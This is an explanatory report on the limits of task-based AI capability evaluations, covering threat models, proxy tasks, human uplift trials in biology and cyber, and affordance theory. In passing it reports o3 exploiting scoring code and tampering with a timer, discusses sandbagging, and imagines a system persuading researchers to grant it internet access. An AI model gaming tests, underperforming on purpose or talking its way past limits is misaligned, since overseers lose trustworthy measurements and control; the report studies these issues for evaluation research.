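# Why task-based capability evaluations may miss novel strategies and unanticipated affordances

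## What task-based evaluations test and how they are used

A task-based evaluation scores an artificial intelligence (AI) model, or a person using it, on tasks that the test's author chose in advance, along with the criteria for success. AI developers and government institutes use these evaluations to judge how dangerous a new model is and what protections it needs before release. The tasks are based on harms that somebody has already thought of.

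Suppose a developer lists ten dangerous tasks, tests a model on all of them, gets low scores and releases the model. Users later find an eleventh harmful use that the list didn't cover. All ten scores may have been accurate, but they are evidence about the eleventh use only to the extent that it resembles the tasks tested.

OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, can crop and transform images while it reasons about them. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reports that o3 stayed below the company's "High" threshold in all three categories of severe risk it tracked: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For photographs of people, the card scores how reliably the model refuses to identify a person (0.95 out of 1 on adversarial requests) and to guess at such things as a stranger's job. Neither test measures how well the model can work out where a picture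 was taken. Within days of the release, people were using it for that, and PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Is Scary Good at Guessing the Location of a Photo* (2025) relayed the worry that a bad actor could find someone's live location from an Instagram story. OpenAI's reply counted "identifying locations in emergency response" among the model's benefits, so the company presumably knew of the ability.

### From threat model to threshold

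Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, define a task as a particular specification of a problem, typically a mapping from inputs to outputs or actions. A capability is broader and covers what a model can do under some achievable set of prompts, tools and effort, whether or not anyone has seen the model do it. Evaluators observe performance on tasks and infer capabilities from it.

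Work on a task-based evaluation begins with a threat model, which describes who might cause a harm, with what resources, and by what pathway, meaning the particular sequence of steps that leads to the outcome. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, its members usually build threat models for cyberattacks by starting from the worst outcomes, which they identify through past attacks, expert surveys and workshops. They then write scenarios that name the attacker, the weakness, the technique and the likely damage. For biology and chemistry, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) sets out two threat models. In CB-1, a model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain known kinds of weapon and to deploy them. In CB-2, a model substitutes for the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced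 team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new kind of weapon.

Next, the evaluators break the pathway into steps and look for bottlenecks, the steps that stop most people who try. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), explains that they do this because a skill becomes dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible pathway to harm. Evaluators therefore test the constraints they have located and do not test pathways that avoid those constraints.

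Most of the steps are too dangerous or too slow to try out in full, so evaluators substitute proxy tasks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives a clear example. Nobody can check whether an amateur with a model could build a bioweapon, but a tester can check whether the model helps someone pass a multiple-choice exam on making a pathogen. Passing the exam is far from building a weapon, and choosing sensible proxies takes, in the paper's words, "an enormous amount of threat modeling". *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes measuring this gap with an index of how similar two tasks are. Before extending a result to dissimilar tasks, researchers would have to show that the proxy predicts performance on similar ones, with an out-of-sample R² above, say, 0.25. R² is the share of the variation in results that a prediction accounts for, so this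 modest threshold could leave nearly three quarters of the variation unexplained.

The next step is elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do through prompts, tools, fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) or more computation. Much of this work is building a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory or a procedure for working in steps. Elicitation can improve results considerably. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model must design RNA sequences without being told their purpose. Mythos 5.1 ordinarily had two hours of tool use and a million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes). When Anthropic gave it 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded reports of an older model's attempts, it did better on every metric.

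Someone then has to score the result, and a score means little without a baseline. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions with images, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. Other tasks are much harder to grade, such as designing DNA fragments that would slip past the screening systems of gene synthesis companies. A grader can recognise only the solutions its author allowed for. Anthropic plans to drop the DNA task, and concedes that its automatic grader may reject some valid approaches and pass some designs that would not work biologically.

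The last step is to compare the results with a threshold, a level of capability at which the developer has promised to act. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company must sufficiently minimise the associated risks before deploying a model that reaches "High", and a model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards even during development.

Scores alone rarely settle this comparison. Mythos 5.1 matched the top human performers on the RNA task, which Anthropic uses as an early sign of CB-2, but Anthropic still placed the model below the CB-2 threshold, largely because experts who worked with it found its original ideas and strategic judgement weak. For CB-1, Anthropic found it hard to say with full confidence whether the model had crossed the threshold, and applied the safeguards as if it had. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers took similar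 precautions in 2025 because they could not rule out that further testing would show a model had crossed a threshold. A low score therefore does not automatically lead to a release without safeguards. However, such precautions are tied to the categories on the list.

### The main forms of test

Question sets are the cheapest form of task-based evaluation. *FUSE* (2026) combines banks of knowledge questions, refusal tests and panels of judges to estimate how far a model can help an adversary progress along a path of misuse. It is unusually explicit about what its threat model omits, including generating images and other media, attacks on the surrounding system, and long stretches of autonomous work by an agent (a model that acts through tools over many steps).

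Agent tasks cover some of that. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 two long virology tasks that each required it to plan how to acquire a pathogen, from beginning to end. It scored 0.81 and 0.87, both above the 0.80 that the company had set as notable. In cybersecurity, the usual agent tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, where an agent must break into a practice system and retrieve a marker, and cyber ranges, which simulate whole networks. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a capture-the-flag agent knows exactly what it is looking for, whereas a real attacker often does not.

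Human uplift studies measure uplift, the change in people's success at a task caused by access to a model, compared with a control condition such as a search engine. To evaluate Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran an uplift trial in which participants wrote virology protocols. The model's system card (2026) lists this trial alongside expert red teaming and automated tests. Results in the laboratory can differ from results on written tasks. CSIS cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants that found no significant effect from mid-2025 models.

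Red teaming is the least rigid of the four. People probe a system as an adversary or a curious user would, looking for harmful uses or failures. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had specialists develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0, which suggests that such ratings depend heavily on who is asking and how. The specialists could choose their own methods, but Anthropic had decided in advance that the scenarios would involve mass harm from chemical or biological weapons.

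Looser methods include open-ended testing, which has no fixed list of tasks and is meant to reveal behaviour or uses that nobody specified. Another is open-world evaluation, in which testers run a long, realistic task a few times and closely review what the agent did.

### What the tests do well

Other laboratories can repeat a fixed task, and a developer can use it to compare successive models. But these comparisons cannot reliably distinguish small differences. When Anthropic updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test, Claude Opus 5 went from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5 from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic does not regard differences of that size as meaningful. A benchmark also stops distinguishing between models once they score near the top.

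Success on a task is stronger evidence about a model's capabilities than failure. Barnett and Thiergart argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) that completing a task conclusively shows that a model can do it, which sets a lower bound on its capabilities. They add that a model that answers 60 percent of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on further questions from the same set. Neither finding sets an upper bound on what the model can do or shows how well it would do on other kinds of tasks.

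Even successful runs need checking, because the agent may not have solved the task as intended. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) documents agents that found the answers directly or exploited the scoring code. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, caught o3 doing this in 5 of 24 runs of a task about speeding up a computation. In some cases the model had tampered with the timer. METR scored the successful hacks as zero, though they did demonstrate a different ability from the one the task was meant to measure.

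### Three reasons for a misleading low score

Evaluators usually attribute missed capabilities to poor elicitation. A tool is missing, two instructions conflict, the model refuses without good reason, or the tester stops too early. According to *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a claim that a model cannot do something "is only as good as the effort spent asking". Attackers may spend more effort than testers. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, 2026) that his firm's agents passed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, with additional training and human expertise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes one developer's framework for listing the standard elicitation techniques without showing that they match what real attackers would do.

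A model may also withhold effort, which researchers call sandbagging. *What Lies Beyond Perception* cites van der Weij and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning can make a model imitate the ability profile of a weaker one. Sandbagging is hard to rule out from the outside. METR saw no sign of it in o3's outputs, but it would not necessarily have been visible there. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) criticizes Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the skills to deceive its overseers, because the company had offered no proof that the model was not sandbagging. The reviewers also objected that the tests covered specific tasks, while the company was claiming that the model lacked a capability.

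The remaining possibility, which the rest of this report examines, is that the evaluation never included the relevant task. This can happen even if the tester elicited the model perfectly and the model performed as well as it could. Better prompts will not help, because there is no task to apply them to. The tests lack coverage, which is the share of relevant uses or pathways that they examine. Nobody can calculate that share, because nobody has a complete list of uses.

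An evaluation can lack a task because nobody noticed an affordance, a possibility for action that arises from a model together with its user, tools and setting. For example, a model's ability to work out where a photo was taken became a stalking concern once the model was given a stranger's Instagram story. A task can also be missing because of a novel strategy, a way of reaching a goal that the test's author did not foresee. The strategy need not be new to the user or to human experts. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) similarly notes that tests built from known software flaws can show whether a model exploits those flaws, but not whether it would find others. Yet CSIS reports that systems in a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, found 18 real, previously unknown vulnerabilities.

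Some harmful uses contain no step that looks dangerous. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) shows that publicly available language models can unmask pseudonymous accounts at scale. The method divides the work into summarising, searching and ranking, each of which looks like ordinary office work. Language models are in this sense a dual-use technology, because the same steps serve both beneficial and harmful ends. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that companies' safety frameworks concentrate on some risks and give less emphasis to others, including unlawful surveillance. The report also summarises OpenAI's Critical level as the point where a model "could introduce unprecedented new pathways to severe harm". Tasks that evaluators derive from known pathways are poorly suited to detecting new ones.

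Evaluators have recognised the problem for some time. Shevlane and colleagues listed "unknown threat models" among the limits of testing in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), and Anthropic warns in its 2026 card that its automated tests may miss the risk from general improvements that make biological research more productive. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes an earlier case in cryptography. For about two decades, academic cryptographers judged systems by the strength of their mathematics, and their proofs held. But when Ross Anderson surveyed fraud against cash machines in 1993, almost all of it came from faulty implementation, deployment mistakes and exploited human procedures. Mathematicians had looked for mathematical attacks, and it was researchers from other backgrounds who later widened the threat model with attacks such as causing hardware errors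 to break a cipher.

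## Uplift: what the number measures and which routes it leaves out

Human uplift studies measure what people achieve with a model, so they come closer than the other tests described so far to the harm that worries governments. Researchers usually split volunteers randomly into two groups and give only one group the model. The main result is often a single number, which readers can easily mistake for everything the model adds.

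### Differences and ratios

Call the share of people who succeed in the control condition *p*₀, and the share who succeed with the model *p*₁. Uplift as a difference is *p*₁ − *p*₀, in percentage points. Uplift as a risk ratio is *p*₁ ÷ *p*₀. (The word "risk" comes from epidemiology, where the outcome is usually an illness.)

The ratio and the difference can each mislead on their own. A rise from 1 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000 is fivefold but only 0.04 percentage points, so if a thousand people tried, the model would add 0.4 successes on average. A rise from 50% to 60% is only 1.2-fold but would add a hundred. A rise of 0.04 points may still matter a great deal if one success could kill thousands, and no trial of ordinary size would detect it.

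The ratio can't be calculated when nobody succeeds without the model, as with a wholly new use, because that would mean dividing by zero. The difference still works, since a rise from 0% to 2% is 2 percentage points. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, a position paper by Michelle Vaccaro and three colleagues, uses the ratio as its main measure. It treats uplift from a zero baseline as infinite and as a "novel-capability flag" that calls for the closest scrutiny. That seems a sensible rule, though a small trial can raise the flag by chance. If none of 76 control participants succeeds, the true success rate without the model could still be nearly 4%. The flag is also limited to tasks that somebody has thought to include in the evaluation.

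### Two pathways, one of them tested

Suppose two independent pathways lead to the same harm, and a trial covers only the first. On the first, access to the model raises the success rate from 5% to 7%, a difference of 2 percentage points and a ratio of 1.4. On the untested second pathway, it raises the rate from 0% to 2%.

Someone who tries both routes fails only if both attempts fail. Without the model, the chance of that is 0.95 × 1.00 = 0.95, which leaves a 5% chance of success. With the model, it is 0.93 × 0.98 = 0.9114, which leaves 8.9%. The true rise is therefore 3.9 points, of which the trial measured 2, or about half. The true ratio of the success rate with the model to the rate without it is about 1.8.

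The total depends on the assumption of independence. If the only people who succeed on the second pathway would have succeeded on the first anyway, the total stays at 7% and the trial has missed nothing. Someone with time for only one attempt would choose the first pathway and gain the 2 percentage points that the trial measured. The trial would miss more if there were more untested pathways. With ten like the second, a group that tried all eleven pathways would succeed 24% of the time, and the trial would have measured about a tenth of the increase.

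Even uplift through the tested routes is hard to detect. By the standard formula, a randomised controlled trial (RCT) needs about 2,200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success rate from 5% to 7%. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience of running uplift studies. The median study they discussed had 110 participants.

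### Three trials from 2026

Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the 153-participant laboratory trial that CSIS cited. By early 2025, models had begun to beat experts on written tests. One of the researchers recalls, in a post on the trial's lessons published by METR (2026), that o3 outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But it was unclear whether a novice could use such answers to do laboratory work.

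*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of whether LLMs help novices with laboratory work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience worked alone, in four-hour sessions, on five tasks: micropipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. One group could use the internet, but the organisers blocked every AI tool that they knew of. The other group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their safety classifiers.

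The preregistered main outcome was completing cell culture, cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have done anything from cutting the success rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. One more success in the model group would have raised the ratio to 0.99.

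Almost everyone had expected more people to finish. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists beforehand. Their forecasts were 12% without models and 27% with them. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

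There were signs of a smaller benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without, and they did so about six days sooner. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing the data, they pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated a 1.42-fold uplift (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62) for a hypothetical "typical" task in this kind of work. People often quote this estimate from the trial as about 1.4-fold. The same analysis gave 1.32 for finishing the core sequence.

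*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices at a computer instead. Ten people from outside the sciences worked through six sets of biology questions, alternating between having access to several models and having only the internet. Another 47 people, who could program, typically did one longer coding or design task each, under one of the two conditions. Time limits ran up to 13 hours.

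The headline result of Zhang and colleagues' study is that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, and the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) repeats that wording. But the accuracies in the paper rise from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly 3.5-fold. The 4.16 is probably an odds ratio, since the confidence interval beside it (2.63 to 6.87) is for an odds ratio. Odds are successes divided by failures, so 5% is 1 to 19 and 17% is about 1 to 5. The odds ratio is always further from 1 than the ratio of the accuracies (the risk ratio), and the gap widens as success becomes common. For example, a rise from 50% to 80% is 1.6-fold as a risk ratio and fourfold as an odds ratio. The gain in the study is large on any measure, but "about 3.5 times, or 12 percentage points" is a fairer summary.

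The table gives some results from both biology studies as differences and as ratios. The laboratory rows show how many people succeeded, and the other rows show average scores.

| Study | Task | Without models | With models | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Core laboratory sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.79 |
| Hong and colleagues | Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | +13.5 | 1.25 |
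| Zhang and colleagues | Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | +22.6 | 5.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | +30.9 | 4.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues | "Fragment" coding task | 16.7% | 77.8% | +61.1 | 4.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | −4.8 | 0.92 |
| Zhang and colleagues | "Evasion" coding task | 0% | 0% | 0 | undefined |

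The virology test shows the largest ratio, and the "Fragment" task shows by far the largest difference. Long-Form Virology is the one benchmark where models did not help, but the organisers had given every participant the published paper the task is based on, which left little for the models to add. Other weaknesses of the study are that participants knew which condition they were in and that a few found some of the questions online.

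The third trial, which the UK AI Security Institute commissioned from RAND, concerned cyberattacks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three attack chains, each a series of linked challenges that made up a whole operation. Half had access to models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. On the easiest chain, access raised completion by 18 points among novices and by 5 among people with a technical background. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI, and most estimates were not statistically significant.

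An 18-point rise could be tenfold (from 2% to 20%) or only 1.3-fold (from 60% to 78%). Aguirre and colleagues also found that novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times for the technical group, but this was not significant either.

### Why the results differ

Differences between models explain little of this, because participants in all three trials had access to o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a version of Claude Opus 4. The trials differed in their tasks, participants, safeguards and how researchers measured success.

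The biggest gains came where the answer was text or code. In the lab, a novice also has to keep cells free of contamination and judge by eye whether they are healthy. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study, names such skills as one of the main barriers for untrained people. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Models also made mistakes that a beginner could not catch. In molecular cloning, participants with models ordered materials sooner, but they were no more likely to get the order right because the models often produced wrong sequences.

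A second difference is that Zhang and colleagues scored answers one at a time, whereas the other two trials reported how many people finished a long chain of steps. Completion rates can miss a good deal of uplift. If nobody can do the last step, they show none, even when a model gets everyone through all the earlier ones. Something like this may have happened in both trials. Active Site's novices got further with models but did not finish more often. In the RAND trial, novices benefited most on the first questions of each chain, which Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift. Such gains matter if an attacker can get the last step done in some other way.

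The users also limited what the models could contribute. On a test of molecular biology, the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study scored 0.253 with models, while the best model alone scored 0.492. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded a photograph, even though the models could have analysed images of their cells. An uplift figure therefore measures how much the study's participants gained from the model, and more practised users might gain much more.

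It is less clear who benefits most. The RAND trial suggests that novices do, whereas *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. Both could be true, since the easiest attack chain may have left the technical group little room to improve.

The studies also differ in how much safeguards hindered participants. Half of the RAND participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more further attempts. In Zhang and colleagues' study, almost 90% of participants with models showed no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards.

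### What a trial leaves out

Paskov and colleagues' interviewees had worked on 16 uplift studies between them, seven of which dealt with worst-case misuse. Several said that a real attacker can choose among many strategies, but a study has to pick a few, as one expert put it, "in order to be able to study anything at all". The same expert warned that finding no uplift on one specified pathway does not rule out uplift on pathways that nobody studied. Paskov and colleagues conclude that researchers can defend such restrictions only if they state them clearly and match them to their research question. They worry that policymakers will read a result from one pathway as a result about overall risk.

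Interviews with 16 people, most of them in the United States and only one at an AI company, cannot show how much uplift the untested routes would provide. Showing that requires cases where someone went back and tried another route.

Within months, RAND researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that runs commands itself, using Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6 (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). In the original trial, people had spent up to eight hours on the harder challenges with a chatbot and almost always failed. The agent solved each one in under an hour, with simple prompts that showed no real knowledge of security, and the whole set cost less than $20. In one case, an agent saved time by building on what a different model had already done to the target.

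The original trial measured how advice affected a person who still had to carry out the attack. It did not test handing the whole job to an agent. Part of the change must come from the newer models, however, and RAND's comparison cannot separate their effect from that of handing over the job. Agents also do not always succeed. *Beyond Automation* (2026) reports a study of 40 penetration testers, people who break into systems with the owner's permission. In that study, Claude Code, running on the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and working alone, failed to gain a foothold on any internal machine.

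In biology, the corresponding route is still largely unexplored. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary, notes that neither of the two biology studies covers a novice who designs an experiment with AI and leaves the bench work to trained staff or an automated laboratory. Delegating the bench work would remove most of the physical obstacles in the Active Site trial. That trial also supplied the materials and blocked email, messaging and posting on forums, so it could not measure how well a novice with a model would obtain supplies or persuade an expert to help.

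Whether a trial finds uplift can also depend on which domain it tests. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) uplift that Amazon ran on a model before release. In all, 527 people with little relevant training wrote attack plans, and experts scored the plans without knowing who had used the model. Amazon counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and amounted to at least a tenth of the scoring scale. Only the radiological plans met that standard, so a trial of biology alone would have found no material uplift.

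Even within a domain, the results depended on what participants asked the model to do. Some wrote a plan with the model from the start, while others used it to revise a plan they had already written. In at least one domain, one of these uses significantly improved the plans and the other significantly worsened them. Each scenario also fixed the target, the weapon and the budget, so the trial could not show whether the model would have made other choices easier.

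An uplift figure also depends on the control condition. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that the company Reflection ran on its model Beam, in which the comparison group used another AI model, Kimi K3. The result was not statistically significant. Comparing against another model makes sense if the question is how much one more release adds to the danger, but a series of such comparisons can conceal a large total increase. If each of ten successive models gave 1.1 times the success rate of the one before, every release would look harmless, yet the last would give about 2.6 times the original rate. An expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this a "boiling frog" problem.

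### Why researchers restrict the task anyway

Uplift studies need restrictions to produce a causal estimate. The two groups must differ only in their access to the model, and researchers must be able to score the outcome in the same way for everyone. If participants could pursue any harmful goal, one might plan a fraud and another a break-in, and researchers could not fairly judge which group had done better. If researchers chose the outcome after seeing the results, they could nearly always find one on which the groups differed by chance. Red teams work without these restrictions. Gupta and colleagues value red teaming for proving that a dangerous capability exists, but point out that it cannot show on its own whether a model systematically improves people's results.

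A null result on a well-defined task is informative too. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* gives a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect that should worry a safety researcher. In the Active Site trial, the upper bound of the confidence interval for the core sequence was 2.62, so a fivefold increase is unlikely for novices using mid-2025 chatbots on that sequence, but a doubling is quite possible. Positive results show developers where to act. Amazon added training data and content filters aimed at the radiological uplift, and when it repeated the test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

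Trials also differ in how much they restrict participants. Active Site gave its participants only high-level goals and no protocols, and had them choose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could reach each goal in any way the laboratory's stock allowed. Such a trial could reveal a method its designers had not foreseen, provided the method led to one of the goals they had set.

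*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* goes further and argues that uplift should be a core safety metric. Benchmarks measure the model, but not what a person can do with it. Red-team exercises usually stop once the model produces harmful text, and rarely check what the same person could have done with a search engine. The paper therefore recommends testing at least three conditions: people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. The model-alone condition shows whether people added anything to the model's output or merely passed it on. In the RAND case, this condition would have been the most informative.

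The paper also recommends treating a missed danger as a worse error than a false alarm, and running trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters. To claim safety, researchers should test whether the effect lies within limits set beforehand, rather than rely on the absence of a significant difference. The paper warns that strict corrections for testing many outcomes at once can hide real risks. Amazon, by contrast, applied a strict correction and counted uplift as material only if the model helped both with writing a plan and with revising one. This guards against false alarms, but a model that helped greatly with only one of the two would have passed.

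The paper is less convincing where it presents the ratio as comparable across tasks and studies. A ratio of 2 may mean that twice as many people succeeded, or that their written plans earned twice as many marks, and doubling the marks need not double anyone's chance of success. The ratio also varies by task. In Anthropic's tests, which the paper includes in its review of earlier trials, Claude Opus 4 had a ratio of 2.5 on one biological planning task and 1.82 on another.

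Human trials can also take months, by which time the model may be out of date. The paper proposes predicting the uplift of new models from their benchmark scores, using a regression based on earlier trials, and running new trials mainly when the prediction crosses a threshold. This could make testing much faster, but only for the kinds of task that already have trials.

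## Affordances: uses that depend on the model, the user and the setting

RAND's researchers used a new affordance when they gave their hacking challenges to an agent instead of having a person work with a chatbot. This affordance depended on the model, its tools and the person together. The word "affordance" acquired several meanings as it came into use in AI, and these suggest different things for an evaluator to look for.

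### From postboxes to AI systems

The psychologist James Gibson coined the noun "affordance". *The Theory of Affordances* (1979) defines the affordances of an environment as what it offers an animal, "either for good or ill". A surface at knee height affords sitting, but a child's knees are lower than an adult's, so measuring the surface alone won't show who can sit on it. Gibson also gives the example of a postbox, which lets someone who can write a letter post it in a community with a postal system, but is only a container without that system.

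For Gibson, an affordance exists whether or not anyone wants to use it. A postbox affords posting even if you have no letter to post today. A stone can be a missile, a paperweight, a hammer or a pendulum bob, and Gibson thought the environment might have many affordances that no animal had yet used. By the same reasoning, on the day of its release o3 could have helped a stalker find someone from a photograph, before anybody had tried it.

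Gibson thought people can usually perceive basic affordances directly, without much learning, as when they see that a ledge will take their weight. His view fits language models less well, because a chat window looks much the same whatever the model behind it can do.

Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist, introduced the word "affordance" to design in a 1988 book on everyday objects. In *Affordance, Conventions and Design (Part 2)* (1999), he complains that designers have misused it and accepts some of the blame. He had been writing about *perceived* affordances, the actions a user believes are possible, which can differ from the real ones. Any screen within reach affords touching, for example, but only some screens respond. Designers mostly care about perceived affordances, but safety evaluators need to know about the real ones, including any that nobody has perceived yet.

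Gaver (1991), in *Technology Affordances*, had already separated affordances from the information that reveals them. An affordance is perceptible if something reveals it, and hidden if it exists but people have to infer it from other evidence. It is false if something suggests it but it doesn't exist, as when a chatbot's fluency leads people to trust it with a job it can't do. The uses that evaluators miss are hidden affordances. Gaver adds that people often find affordances by acting. Looking at a door handle may not show that it turns, but pressing down on it will. Similarly, some uses of a model may become apparent only to someone who has worked with it for a while and follows up each odd result.

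Kaptelinin and Nardi (2012) describe the affordances of technology as a three-way relation between a person, the means they use and the environment. This fits the broad sense of "affordance" in AI, in which the possible uses depend on the model, user, tools and setting.

In AI auditing, "affordance" usually has a narrower meaning. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues at Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI models, published *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* in January 2024. The paper defines affordances as the environmental resources and opportunities for influencing the world available to an AI system. Its examples include internet access, code interpreters, robotic hardware and the number of people the system interacts with.

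In this definition, the AI system takes the place of Gibson's animal, and affordances are things outside the system, such as a web browser. In the broader sense, an affordance is a use, such as finding the street where a stranger lives, which requires a browser, a capable model and a user with a photograph.

The narrower meaning is convenient for auditors, because they can list a system's tools and a developer can remove them. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), also at Apollo, keep this definition but separate affordances from permissions and from the deployment context. An agent in a hospital might have an email tool (an affordance) but be allowed only to draft messages (a permission), and the hospital and the agent's job there are its deployment context. They advise considering every action that an affordance could enable. This is much harder than listing the tools, especially for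 a web browser, which people could use in so many ways.

### What it means that a model "can" do something

Sharkey and colleagues also distinguish several kinds of capability. Suppose that a user wants to know on which street a photograph was taken.

- **Absolute capabilities** are everything that a system could do given any hypothetical set of affordances. If the model has the necessary skill, it has this absolute capability even while its files sit in storage and nobody can run it.
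- **Contextual capabilities** are what the system could do right now, with the affordances it has. If the developer offers the model as a text-only service, it can't receive the photograph at all. Suppose that the developer then adds image uploads and a browser, and that the model can tell the city from the picture but not the street.
- **Reachable capabilities** also include what the system could do with any further affordances it could obtain from where it is. The model could use its browser to open a collection of street photographs and match the shopfronts, so naming the street is reachable.
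- **Behaviours** are what the system actually does, and in what context. They are its realised capabilities. If nobody has uploaded such a photograph, or the model refuses to help, naming the street is still reachable but the model has never done it.

Evaluators see only how the model behaves under test conditions. If they switch the browser off, perhaps to make the results repeatable, they will correctly report that the model can name the city but not the street. Someone using the finished product with the browser on could find the street.

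A system can also acquire affordances through people. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a very capable system whose only contact with the world is a terminal used by researchers. Its contextual capabilities would be small, but its reachable capabilities would be large because it might persuade the researchers to give it internet access.

In this scheme, adding a tool expands a system's contextual and reachable capabilities but leaves its absolute ones unchanged. Sharkey and colleagues count the standing instructions in a system's prompt as part of the system, however, so changing them can change even its absolute capabilities. Their example is a model with no hacking skill that gains some when its prompt includes the manual for a hacking program.

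Taken literally, "any hypothetical set of affordances" is too broad. It would include a tool that does the whole job, so any model that could pass on a request would count as absolutely capable of almost anything. Defining capability by the prompts, tools and effort that people could actually provide avoids this problem, but someone has to judge what people could provide. Several of the best-known surprises happened because testers judged this too narrowly or did not consider it at all.

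### Uses that people found later

OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, and its paper showed the model failing most simple arithmetic problems, such as multiplication. According to Gwern, a writer who has followed language models closely, early users found a way around this that July. Some were playing AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3. They set up a fictional dialogue in which a character worked through the problem step by step, and the model began to get answers right.

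At first, it took persistence to find wording that got a model to reason step by step. In the discussion under *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*, an early forum post about the technique, one experimenter recalls almost quitting several times. Finding wording that worked later became very easy. *Impact of "Let's think step by step is all you need"* quotes the abstract of a paper that reports making models "decent" reasoners by adding one sentence, "Let's think step by step", before each answer.

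Matuschak notes in *Chain-of-thought reasoning* that the best-known academic paper on the method appeared 19 months after the GPT-3 paper, and concludes that a publicly released model was "much more capable than we'd thought". If Gwern's dates are right, some hobbyists knew about the method within months, but it was slow to reach the research literature, and academic groups rediscovered it more than once.

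A tester in 2020 could have found this using the arithmetic tasks already on the list, but they would have had to think of letting the model write out its working before grading the answer. A test that accepts only a number doesn't allow that.

CeSIA's *Limitations*, part of a textbook from a French AI safety centre, describes how GPT-4 at first appeared unable to control the video game Minecraft. A project called Voyager then built a scaffold that let the model play, using only ordinary queries and no access to its internals. To anticipate this, a tester would have had to think of using a language model to play the game and then write the software to connect them. Asking GPT-4 in a chat window whether it could play Minecraft would have shown very little.

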